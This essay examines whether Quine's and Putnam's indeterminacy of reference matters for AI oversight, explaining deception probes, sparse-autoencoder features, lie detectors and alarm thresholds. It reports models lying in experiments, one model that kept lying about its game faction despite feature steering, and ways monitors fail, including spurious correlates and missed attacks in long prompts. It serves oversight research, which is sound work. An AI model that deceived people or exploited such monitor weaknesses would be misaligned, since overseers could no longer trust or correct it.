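# Whether It Matters for AI Oversight That the Reference of Model Features Is Indeterminate

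## What is a model feature, and what does it mean to say what it refers to?

A large language model is a neural network that turns input text into output text through a long chain of arithmetic, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with recognisable properties of the text or the model's behaviour. They call these patterns features and give them names such as "French", "typos" or "deception". People who oversee an AI system could monitor the "deception" feature while the system runs and treat its activity as an alarm.

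The alarm is useful only if the feature's name is right, and philosophers of language have long disagreed about what could make a name right. The twentieth-century American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that nothing uniquely determines what a word refers to. If they were right about human words, the same is presumably true of the labels on features, though what a label refers to can be unsettled in more than one way.

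### Rabbits and liars

Quine gives the example of a speaker who says "rabbit" whenever a rabbit runs past. A listener could take the word to stand for rabbits or for undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still joined to a living animal. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at one points at the other. Counting doesn't settle the matter, even though one rabbit has many parts, because the listener can reinterpret the counting words too, so that "one rabbit" means parts that belong to a single animal. With enough adjustments of this kind, both readings make every sentence true in the same circumstances, and Quine concluded that no observation of the speaker could favour either.

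Suppose that researchers want a monitor for deception. They instruct a model to lie in half of their examples and to be honest in the other half, find a feature that is active only in the lying half, and label it "deception". Every lie in those examples came with an instruction to lie, so the feature may instead track "the prompt mentions lying". In this case, the next input could distinguish the two readings. If a user asks for a translation of a line that a liar speaks in a play, the prompt mentions lying, but a faithful translation deceives nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran existing deception probes on honest recitals and translations of this sort and often got false alarms.

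The rabbit case is an example of *idle indeterminacy*, in which different ways of assigning reference agree on every possible output, every disposition (what the speaker or system would do in circumstances that may never arise) and every effect of an intervention. The deception case is an example of an *underdetermined label*, for which several candidate conditions fit all the inputs examined so far but differ on some possible input not yet examined.

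When data collection ends, the cases look alike because in each one, two readings fit the same evidence. The definitions don't settle whether Quine's argument about rabbits gives an overseer any reason to worry about liars.

### From text to vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by using the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can come to carry information about whether a river was mentioned earlier. Recording the activity at one layer gives one vector per token, and the monitors in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) take these vectors as input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, recorded at the last token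 of the prompt, which show the network's state just before it begins its answer.

Researchers call a single position in such a vector a neuron, and early work on image networks hoped to find one property per neuron. In practice many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest model the vector *h* is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

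h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The number fᵢ is how strongly property i is present, and wᵢ is the direction that represents it. If the directions have length 1, projecting *h* onto wᵢ gives fᵢ plus an extra term fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) for every other property j. These extra terms are zero when the directions are mutually perpendicular, but a space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

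Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that wᵢ·wⱼ = −½ for each pair. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and *h* is zero, the same vector as when none is present. The arrangement works as long as properties rarely occur together.

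All this is a model of the network, and nobody can look up the network's true directions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes features as unseen entities that researchers must posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

### The component and the property

In this literature, "feature" sometimes means a component inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes the property that the component represents, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' terms, which call the component the *vehicle* and the property its *content*. It is simplest to keep "feature" for the component, "content" for what it represents, and "label" for the human word that an overseer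 attaches to it.

*Reference* is the relation between a term or a feature and the things it stands for. The *extension* of a term is the set of all things or cases it applies to, so the extension of "rabbit" contains every past, present and future rabbit. The extension of "deception" includes cases that nobody has recorded and some that nobody has imagined. An overseer who labels a feature "deception" infers from a small sample of cases that the feature and the word have the same extension.

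Philosophers call an explanation of what gives a feature its content a theory of content. Williams and colleagues write that such a theory would have to explain what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or of cat-shaped things. They list several possible sources of content: the inputs that activate the component, the outputs it helps to produce, the examples in training, and its relations to other components. These sources can support different answers. Suppose a feature becomes active when a prompt mentions lying and makes the model's answers more evasive. It represents talk of lying if we go by its inputs, but something closer to evasion if we go by its outputs.

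The ordinary meanings of "deceive" and "lie" are not entirely settled either. On the standard philosophical definitions, which Williams and colleagues summarise, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is controversial. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by stipulating that a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther at the time. An actor in the same role would not be lying on the standard definition. So two research teams can apply the word "lie" to different cases even before they examine a network's internals.

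### How a monitor gets its label

One method starts with a label and looks for a feature that matches it. Researchers do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. Their findings informed monitors that now run in Google's public Gemini models.

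Security experts first sorted short prompts. Some were attacks, such as a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases. Others only resembled attacks, such as a request to explain the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The team ran the prompts through the model and stored the vector of every token at one middle layer. Then they fitted the probes. The plainest kind, a linear probe, consists of a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the vector, and a constant *b*. For a prompt of n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ it computes

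score = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure adjusts *w* and *b* until the attacks score close to 1 and the harmless prompts close to 0. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible vectors, and to this direction the label "attack" now attaches. For a deception probe the procedure is the same and the examples are lies and honest answers.

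A probe's good fit to its training data is, by itself, weak evidence that it has found a real signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit perfectly whether or not there is any signal. The paper therefore scores the probe only on examples it was not trained on, and repeats the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see how well a probe scores when the labels are meaningless. These checks guard against chance fits, but they don't rule out that the probe is tracking a second condition that accompanies the intended one throughout the dataset, because the held-out examples come from the same dataset and share its flaw.

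The other route starts from the features and names them afterwards. A *sparse dictionary* splits a network's activity into a large number of parts, of which only a few are active at any moment. Researchers usually obtain one with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that turns each vector *h* into a much longer list *z* of mostly zeros and then rebuilds *h* from it:

z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

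Here σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the constants *b* and *c* so that the copy ĥ comes close to *h* while few entries of *z* are active. Each column of D is a direction, and so a candidate feature, but it has not yet been described in words.

A feature's label comes from looking at the texts that activate it. In an example from *DECODE* (2026), a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" suggests the label "mathematics", and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" suggests "typos". Because there are many thousands of features, labeling is automated. In the procedure of *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model receives ten documents that activate a feature and ten that do not, and writes down what the first ten have in common. Many different conditions could separate the same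 twenty documents, and *DECODE* warns that automatic explainers are prone to unfaithful explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes evaluating features without written descriptions, by testing whether a person can tell activating texts from the rest.

Researchers have built monitors using these descriptions. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that uses 1,598 features from a sparse dictionary, chosen because their descriptions matched keywords such as "lie" and "deceit". A classifier then learned how to weight them.

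Even an accurate description of a feature leaves open what the feature does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the claim that some decoder can extract information about the property from the activity to the claim that an account of the feature predicts what happens in altered conditions it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports only the lower levels. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tried to support a higher-level claim by turning features with deception-related labels up and down in a model that was lying about its faction in a game, but the model kept lying. The experimenters could not tell whether the dictionary had missed the mechanism or the automatic labels were inaccurate.

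### Setting the alarm

A score becomes an alarm once someone chooses a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted count of errors on a separate set of prompts. A missed attack had weight 5, a false alarm on a question that only resembled an attack had weight 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic had weight 50, since nearly all traffic is harmless. The alarm therefore depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, as well as on a label. Choosing a threshold that catches more cases can greatly increase false alarms. The main lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* catches most lies with false alarms on only 0.1% of honest answers, but catching more than 99% of lies pushes false alarms above 10%.

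Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1, one that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every pair wrong gets 0.

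An AUROC is always measured on a particular set of inputs. Inputs are *off-distribution* when they differ in kind from those used to fit the model or monitor. A difference in length alone can make inputs off-distribution. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the averaging probe above missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

A perfect AUROC can also leave a label underdetermined. von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers from three language models under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and false answers under instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". The instruction alone therefore predicts which answers are true. A detector of truth would score 1, but so would a detector of persona instructions whose output did not depend on the answer. To tell the two detectors apart, the researchers put both the true and the false answer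 after the same persona instruction, so that the instruction no longer predicted which was true. If Quine was right, no such test can distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part".

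## How did Quine and Putnam argue that nothing fixes what a word refers to?

Quine's rabbit example works only if the listener reinterprets the counting words along with "rabbit", and critics have doubted that all the necessary reinterpretations are compatible. According to *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005), Quine later almost entirely abandoned this argument for one that doesn't require reinterpreting the counting words.

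Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, builds the new argument on a *proxy function*, which assigns each object a different proxy. He then reinterprets the whole language at once. A name that stood for an object now stands for the object's proxy, and a predicate that applied to certain objects now applies to their proxies. People still utter the same sentences in the same circumstances, and every true sentence stays true.

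### A world of three objects

Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, uses a mapping that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, and the moon to London. Suppose for simplicity that nothing else exists and that only London is foggy. The two readings of a small language then look like this:

| Expression | Standard reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
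| "Everest" | Everest | the moon |
| "the moon" | the moon | London |
| "is foggy" | London | Everest |
| "is a mountain" | Everest | the moon |
| "is higher than" | moon–Everest, moon–London, Everest–London | London–moon, London–Everest, moon–Everest |

On the new reading, "London is foggy" is about Everest. It is still true, because "is foggy" now applies to the proxies of foggy things, and Everest is London's proxy. Everest itself doesn't have to be foggy. "Everest is foggy" was false and is still false. "Everest is higher than London" is now about the moon and Everest, in that order, and is still true because that pair is on the new list for "is higher than". "Something is higher than everything else" was true because of the moon and is now true because of London.

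To see why this always works, write f for the mapping, a for the object that a name originally stood for, and P for the set of things to which a predicate originally applied. On the new reading the name stands for f(a) and the predicate applies to the set f(P) of all proxies of members of P. Then

f(a) is in f(P) exactly when a is in P

because no two objects share a proxy. If the mapping had sent both London and the moon to Everest, "the moon is foggy" would have become true, and so would "London is the moon". Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, so they keep theirs too. "Everything" and "something" make no trouble either, since each object in the domain is the proxy of exactly one object and the new reading leaves none out. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, gives the full proof, which proceeds step by step from simple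 sentences to complex ones. Three objects allow six such mappings, and five of them change what at least one name refers to.

The proxies can also come from outside the original domain. Quine suggests that "Tabitha", the name of a cat, could designate the whole cosmos minus the cat, or the set whose only member is the cat. If every other term for a physical body is reinterpreted in the same way, no observation counts against the result. People still say "There's a rabbit" when they see a rabbit, whatever "rabbit" denotes. Quine holds that whole sentences connect language to what speakers see and hear, and a proxy function leaves those connections unchanged.

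Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, traces the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, who showed in 1893 that one could exchange the objects that the terms of arithmetic stand for without changing the truth value of any sentence. For example, Julius Caesar could be the number 5, provided that the rest of arithmetic was reinterpreted to match. According to Greimann, Quine introduced proxy functions in 1964 to reduce one kind of object to another. In his 1968 essay "Ontological Relativity", he used them to argue that there is no objective difference between saying what objects a theory is about and replacing those objects with others. By his 1980 lectures he was applying the idea to everything, commenting that "Everything remains true that was true before".

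### Cats and cherries

Keeping truth values the same is a weak requirement. "London is foggy" and "Everest is a mountain" are both true, but nobody would offer one as an interpretation of the other. Nimtz objects that speakers accept "It's raining" on some days and reject it on others, so an adequate interpretation has to match the sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. The three-object example did not address whether the reinterpretation would still work if the fog moved from London to the moon.

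Putnam met this requirement in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" in the sentence "A cat is on a mat" so that what they apply to depends on the possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been. He left the meaning of "on" unchanged.

| Kind of world | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
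| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

In the first kind of world, the reinterpreted sentence means that a cherry is on a tree, which is true there. In the third kind, it means that a cherry is on a quark, which is never true. So the sentence is true in exactly the worlds where it was true before. The actual world is of the first kind, so on this reading our word "cat" refers to cherries.

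The table preserves the truth value of one sentence but could easily change that of others, such as "Cats have fur". Putnam proved the general result in an appendix. He chose a one-to-one mapping for each possible world separately, and within each world he shifted names and predicates together, as in the London example. Every sentence then keeps its truth value in every world, for the reason already given, although the words may refer to quite different things.

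Williams extends the proof to a much richer language with tenses, adverbs and words such as "I" and "now". The philosopher Vann McGee has disputed whether the result holds in full generality once a language combines "something" and "everything" with "possibly" and "necessarily", but Williams replies that a different formal set-up avoids the objection. The extended proof allows a new mapping for every occasion of speech. So if truth conditions alone constrain interpretation, there is no fact about whether a word has kept its referent from one moment to the next.

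### What Quine counts as evidence

Quine argues that even a more thorough investigation would not show which reading is right. Children learn their language by watching what other people say in situations they share, and by having their own attempts corrected. Quine concludes that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what such behaviour can convey. He imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist tries the word out when the next rabbit appears and notes whether the speakers assent. The linguist has only this kind of evidence, and the speakers themselves had nothing more when they learned the word.

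Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, speaks of people's dispositions to respond to what they can publicly observe, so this evidence includes the answers speakers would give to questions that nobody ever asks. A linguist who knew all of these answers would still find that "rabbit" could stand for rabbits or for their cosmic complements. In Nimtz's formulation, the thesis is that there is no fact about what the word refers to, not that there is a fact nobody can know.

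The thesis therefore implies nothing about what happens when evidence is incomplete. Quine also mentions someone who has seen only white swans, who may be undecided when faced with a black one and may have to settle by convention whether to call it a swan. Here the candidate extensions of "swan" disagree about a bird the speaker has met. The proxy argument doesn't depend on such indecision and would apply equally to a speaker with a firm answer about every bird. The problem is different again when researchers fit a "deception" label only to instructed lies. The feature is already disposed to respond, or not to respond, to a lie that nobody asked for, but the researchers haven't checked which.

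Quine accepted that people can say what "rabbit" refers to once they have chosen a way to translate it. In our own language we normally translate each word as itself, so "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and he thought the indeterminacy was harmless.

### Rival translations of whole sentences

The proxy argument does not change the meaning of whole sentences, at least if meaning consists in truth conditions. Quine also held a stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation. He claimed that two linguists could each write a translation manual that fits everything the speakers are disposed to do, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not interchangeable. Quine calls the indeterminacy of reference trivial and indisputable by comparison, because compensating changes within a single sentence are enough to produce it. Under the stronger thesis, the translations of the whole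 sentence still differ, and only different translations of other sentences compensate for the difference.

Quine doubted that anyone could illustrate the stronger thesis with a real language, since two teams would have to translate the same unknown language from scratch. But he discussed an artificial example by Gerald Massey, in which a second translation manual turns affirmation into negation, "and" into "or", and "all" into "some". Suppose a speaker volunteers a sentence that the ordinary manual translates as "It is cold and it is wet". The second manual translates it as "It is not cold or it is not wet" and treats the speaker as denying it. Denying that sentence means holding that it is cold and wet, so both manuals fit the speaker's behaviour even though they conflict on every sentence. Quine thought it gratuitous to treat everything people volunteer as a denial, and had more confidence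 in an example based on measurement in unusual geometries.

Philosophers disagree about whether indeterminate reference entails indeterminate translation. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, reports that Quine denied the entailment. Robert Kirk accepts it and argues that translation is determinate, so reference must be too. The weaker thesis, that reference is indeterminate, is the relevant one for a word used as a label, because it already implies that the word has no unique extension.

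### Causes and natural kinds

The proxy argument shows that many interpretations fit the facts about how words are used. The conclusion that reference is indeterminate also requires the premise that nothing else determines reference, which many philosophers deny.

On a causal theory, a name refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to people's use of it. London has a great deal to do with the history of the word "London" and Everest has very little, so the mapping in the table fails. Putnam replied that the causal theory is "just more theory", meaning more sentences that can be reinterpreted like the rest. If "London" now refers to Everest, and "causes" now relates the proxies of causes to the proxies of their effects, the sentence "London causes people to say 'London'" is still true, so adding it to our beliefs doesn't rule out the new reading.

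David Lewis, an American philosopher, replied that this misunderstands the proposal. Causal theorists claim that causation itself connects words to things, whatever anyone says about it, not that reference becomes determinate because people accept a certain sentence about causation. Reinterpreting the word "causation" doesn't change that connection, just as reinterpreting the word "glue" doesn't loosen a glued chair. Reynolds adds that the burden of proof is on Quine. Because Quine wants to talk us out of the ordinary view of reference, he must start from premises we accept, and at the outset we don't accept that reinterpretations are equal to the standard reading. Reinterpreting the words of each objection may protect his thesis from refutation, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the thesis.

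These replies seem right against Putnam's general manoeuvre, but they don't show that causation picks out one referent for each word. Many things help cause someone to say "tiger", including the animal, its surface and the light it reflects. Nimtz observes that whether causation can separate a tiger from its surface depends on how finely one divides causes. If the tiger and its surface count as one cause, the word could still refer to either.

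Lewis's own proposal relied on the world already being divided into kinds. As van Fraassen (1997) describes it in *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis held that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary. Cats form a natural class, but the things "cat" applies to in Putnam's table, cherries in one world and cats in another, do not. The correct interpretation is the one that assigns the most natural classes to our words while still fitting our use of language, so "cat" refers to cats.

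Lewis's proposal handles Putnam's example, where the deviant reading is plainly a distortion of the ordinary one. Williams points out that deviant interpretations need not be built from the ordinary one. The method logicians use to prove that every consistent set of sentences has a model can make a theory true while its names refer to arbitrary objects, without relying on the intended interpretation. Williams's thesis uses this result against Lewis, who can no longer assume that every rival is a more complicated version of the standard reading. Lewis's proposal also requires an objective distinction between natural and arbitrary classes, which someone who shares Quine's austere view of the evidence has no reason to grant.

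Another way to resist Putnam's construction, which succeeds if use determines only the worlds in which a sentence is true, is to hold that use determines more than this. On this view, "London is foggy" expresses a structured proposition that has London itself as a part, so changing the referent changes what the sentence expresses. Williams regards this response as principled but incomplete, because the leading accounts of how use determines meaning supply only the worlds in which a sentence is true. Its defenders still need to explain why people's use of the sentence should give it a proposition about London and not a matching one about Everest.

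### Does the behaviour really stay the same?

Two objections accept Quine's evidence but deny that proxy functions leave it unchanged. Reynolds notes that Quine treats evidence for an interpretation as evidence for a translation. The new reading of "London is foggy" yields, roughly, the translation "The proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy", where the proxy of London is Everest. If you were standing in a London fog and excellent but misleading evidence convinced you that Everest never existed, you would still accept "London is foggy" but reject the translation. Your dispositions to accept the two sentences therefore differ, so the ordinary translation fits better. Putnam's possible worlds don't help, because assent depends on what you believe, and you can be misled about whether Everest exists even if the two sentences are true in all the same worlds.

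Quine could choose proxies that nobody doubts, such as numbers. Reynolds replies that this leaves a much weaker conclusion, that "London" refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly lead us to doubt. Another repair makes Everest the proxy only if Everest exists, and otherwise leaves London as its own proxy. Even then, the translation permits inferences that nobody would draw from the original sentence, such as that London has a proxy. Alexander George pointed out that the same mismatch would arise if every object were its own proxy and the referents were therefore the standard ones. So the extra inferences can't show that the deviant *referents* are wrong. But they do damage Quine's argument for his conclusion, since he judges schemes of reference by the translations they produce. Greimann similarly objects that Quine's reinterpretations carry commitments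 about what exists that his own test for such commitments fails to detect.

Nimtz argues more ambitiously that use rules out almost every proxy function. People stop saying "It's raining" when the weather changes, but the weather doesn't affect whether they say "Tigers are carnivores", so only some utterances depend on the speaker's situation in this way. If "tiger" referred to a series of numbers, Nimtz reasons, no utterance about tigers could depend on the situation like this, so a proxy must at least appear in the same situations as the original. People also respond to particular parts of a scene. A hiker shouts at the tiger in front of her and ignores the one behind her, so the proxy must share the tiger's location too. The word is also unlikely to apply to a whisker today and a nose tomorrow if the speaker behaves the same way on both days. And since tigers cause people to say "tiger",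 the proxy must be something that can be a cause, which excludes the animal's centre of gravity. The remaining candidates are tigers, their surfaces and perhaps their textures, so reference is still slightly indeterminate, but cosmic complements and cherries are excluded.

A follower of Quine can reply to the early steps that the scene is tied to the whole sentence "There's a tiger", and that a proxy function preserves this tie. To exclude the numbers as referents, one must also assume that a word people use in response to a scene refers to something in that scene. This assumption is plausible and resembles the causal theorist's principle, but speakers' dispositions don't establish it. Nimtz does show that accepting it would rule out the spectacular rivals and leave only those that accompany the tiger wherever it goes.

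### Looking inside the speaker

Quine counts only outward behaviour as evidence of meaning, and for him the wiring of the brain has no bearing on it. He compares speakers to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape, whose twigs and branches may be entirely different inside, and in *Pursuit of Truth* he likens us to dissimilar machines with similar programs. We can inspect a neural network's wiring, so it is fair to ask whether internal facts could single out the standard referents where outward behaviour does not.

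Crispin Wright suggested that psychological simplicity might favour the standard theory of reference over its deviant rivals. In a 1999 doctoral thesis at Glasgow, Calvo Garzon argued that this suggestion makes sense if thinking works like a language, with inner symbols combined into inner sentences, because one could then ask which theory matches those symbols more simply. He argued that it doesn't make sense if the mind resembles the networks that Jeff Elman built in the early 1990s, which took in sentences one word at a time and fed their earlier internal activity back in with each new word. When a network had to predict the next word, words with similar uses came to produce similar patterns of activity. Calvo Garzon concluded that, if the mind works this way, psychological simplicity favours neither the standard theory nor the deviant one.

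The conclusion depends on taking Elman's networks as a model of human thought, and they were a limited one. They were trained only on sentences, whereas people have also seen and touched rabbits. The word "rabbit" occurs in the same places in sentences whatever it refers to, so nobody should expect training on sentences alone to determine that it refers to rabbits rather than to their complements.

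The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that internal facts about networks could support a robust theory of meaning and translation. He relied on a technique by Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell that measures the distances between all the representations inside one network and compares them with the distances inside another. Calvo Garzon answers that this measure still allows a representation in one network more than one translation into the other.

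There is also a simpler reason why we can't decide between proxies by inspection alone. When Quine reassigns "rabbit" to cosmic complements, no neuron fires differently, and no distance between representations changes. A complete record of a speaker's brain, or of a network's activity, is therefore compatible with both readings. To choose one from the record, we would need a principle for how internal activity determines reference, such as the causal theorist's, and Quine would ask what justifies that principle.

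## Why might a deflationist call indeterminate reference harmless?

Quine did not look for such a principle, because he thought no evidence for our theories depends on which objects our words stand for. He did think we need objects. *Pursuit of Truth* explains what we need them for, and by its account a great many other objects would do equally well.

### What objects are for

Someone who sees a white cat facing a dog and bristling could report separately that there is a cat, something white, something facing a dog and something bristling. Those four reports would also be true together if a black cat were sleeping on a white rug while a hedgehog faced a dog and bristled. "A white cat is facing a dog and bristling" rules out that scene because it is about one object that fits all four reports. Speaking of objects also lets us connect what happens at different times. "If a cat eats a spoiled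 fish and sickens, she will thereafter avoid fish" is about the same cat before and after she gets sick.

Objects therefore tie sentences together, and Quine calls them neutral nodes in the structure of a theory. The nodes must stand in the right pattern, but the evidence bears on whole sentences, so other objects in the same pattern would fit the evidence just as well. Quine cites a theorem of logic by which the whole numbers could serve as the objects, once we have put our theory into a suitable logical form. He claims only that we could swap bodies for their proxies, and grants that doing so would be needless and that nobody could have arrived at science by thinking about it that way.

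For Quine, the question of what "rabbit" refers to makes sense only relative to a manual of translation, even within English, where a perverse manual could translate "rabbit" as "cosmic complement of a rabbit". He recommends that we take our home language at face value and translate every word as itself. "Rabbit" then denotes rabbits, whatever they are, and he considers the question settled.

Quine's answer can look like an evasion, since the sentence "'Rabbit' denotes rabbits" uses the word whose reference was in doubt. The philosopher Hartry Field, who calls the answer "a bit obscure", developed a view on which there is nothing to say about reference beyond such trivial sentences.

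### Field's deflationism

According to Heck's *Against Disquotation*, Field championed causal theories of reference for many years before adopting this view, and seems to have given them up when attempts to explain truth conditions in physical terms kept failing. Koons (2003), reviewing Field's 2001 collection of papers, *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, describes a path from "hyper-realist" to Quinean anti-realist. Field's 1994 paper "Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content" is the central statement of the later view.

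Deflationists hold that words such as "true" and "refers" serve a logical purpose and don't name a relation that explains anything. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and they think such equivalences are all there is to the notion of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains that the word is still useful because "Everything Smith says is true" replaces an endless list of claims such as "if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs." But deflationists deny that all true statements share an underlying nature. Political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and physics explains why the earth revolves around the sun, and neither explanation has to appeal to a further property of truth.

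For reference the corresponding schemas are

If b exists, then "b" refers to b and to nothing else.

"P" is true of x if and only if P(x).

If we put "London" for b, we learn that "London" refers to London. If we put "is deceptive" for P, we learn that "is deceptive" is true of an answer exactly when the answer is deceptive. Philosophers call these schemas disquotational because they take a word out of its quotation marks. Disquotationalists think that no other notion of truth or reference is legitimate.

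As Heck points out, Field accepts a surprising consequence of this view: "snow is white" would still have been true if it had meant that pigs fly. To call the sentence true is simply to call snow white, and snow would have been white whatever English speakers meant by their words. Fumerton, in a review of *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, notes that Field restricts the schema to a sentence "as I now understand it", and complains that the corresponding claim about meaning then becomes the tautology that when a sentence means that p, it means that p.

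If truth conditions explain nothing, something else has to explain why people act as they do. Field offers two replacements. One is a mental state's *computational role*, meaning how it interacts with other states and leads to action. The other is what the state *indicates*, meaning how the world tends to be when the person is in that state. Heck illustrates this with a pilot landing a plane. We would normally say the pilot has beliefs about the plane's speed. Field can say instead that the pilot has three internal states. One tends to occur when the plane is too slow and makes the pilot speed up, another tends to occur when it is too fast and makes the pilot slow down, and the third occurs when the speed is right and makes the pilot hold it. These facts explain why the landing succeeds, and none of them is about what the states mean.

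A belief can indicate something other than what we would ordinarily say it is about. In another of Heck's examples, someone's beliefs about events in Bosnia vary reliably only with what *The New York Times* has recently printed, so they indicate the newspaper's contents rather than the events.

### A feature is not a word we understand

The disquotational schemas apply only to language that the speaker already understands. On Field's view, to say that "La nieve es blanca" is true amounts to saying that la nieve es blanca, and someone who knows no Spanish doesn't understand that. Field therefore adds an extended notion of truth that relies on translation:

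A foreign sentence is true if and only if some sentence of mine translates it and is true.

The deflationist can say, with Quine, that we use practical standards to judge which translations are acceptable, and that several may be equally good. On this view, translation doesn't depend on the notion of meaning that the deflationist rejects.

A network's feature is further from English than any Spanish sentence. Suppose that a team has found a direction *w* in a model's activity. The direction is a list of numbers, so there are no quotation marks to remove, and someone must first pair *w* with an English word such as "deception". The schema then implies that the word is true of deceptive answers and of nothing else. But the schema would apply equally well if the team had paired *w* with "talk of lying", so it can't show which pairing is right. Deflationism about the English word therefore doesn't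 address an overseer's worry that the team has mislabelled *w*, because that worry is about the pairing. Heck reports that Field himself recognises that correct translation matters very much in some contexts.

Labels that pass from one team to another also need translating. Heck argues that the schema strictly covers only one's own sentences, as one currently uses them, because other people may mean something different by the same words. Von Klinski and colleagues count some role-play as lying, so a team that adopted their detector but read "lie" in the standard way would misunderstand some of its alarms.

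Fumerton complains more generally that deflationists don't explain how anything can represent without a convention. Something must do so, because words stand for things by convention, and people can set up a convention only if they can already think about those things. The complaint applies especially to features, since nobody agreed on what *w* should stand for, and if it represents anything, it doesn't do so by convention. A deflationist would answer that we can find out which inputs activate *w* and how *w* affects the rest of the network, and that no further fact about representation needs explaining.

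### The harmlessness argument

Quine's neutral nodes and Field's deflationism together suggest an argument that some indeterminacy of reference is harmless to people who oversee AI systems:

1. Suppose that two assignments of reference to a model's features differ only by a proxy function. They then agree on everything the model does, on everything it would do with other inputs, and on the effects of every intervention on its internal activity.
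2. Oversight depends only on what the model does and would do, and on the effects of interventions.
3. So the choice between the two assignments cannot matter to oversight.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Quine and Field wrote about human language and thought and did not apply these ideas to the features of a language model. There are closely related arguments in the philosophy of cognitive science, though the two described here are not about monitoring AI. In a Brains Blog précis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan argues that computational theories of the mind should describe causal mechanisms without presupposing representation or meaning, and that we add talk of content as a gloss that suits our purposes. *Deflationist Cognitive Science* (2024), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Sanchez Gomez, describes a strategy that develops ideas from Field and Egan. Sanchez Gomez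 replaces truth conditions with what states indicate in standard computational explanations, and argues that this undermines a familiar case for realism about representation.

A log of three answers from a model can illustrate the first premise. Answer 2 was deceptive, and the monitor blocked it. We can assign each answer a proxy, which is the next answer in the log, or answer 1 in the case of answer 3. On the new reading, "answer 2" names answer 3, and "deceptive" and "blocked" apply to answer 3. The sentence "Answer 2 was deceptive and the monitor blocked it" is still true. The events are also the same on both readings, since the feature had the same activity and crossed the same threshold, and the monitor kept the same text from the user.

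The result is different if someone reinterprets only one word. A colleague who thinks "deceptive" applies to the answer after the deceptive one, but uses every other word normally, would clear answer 2 and object to answer 3. This would be an ordinary and possibly serious misunderstanding, which the two of you would discover in a single conversation about the log. The reinterpretation in the first premise is harmless because it changes all the words at once.

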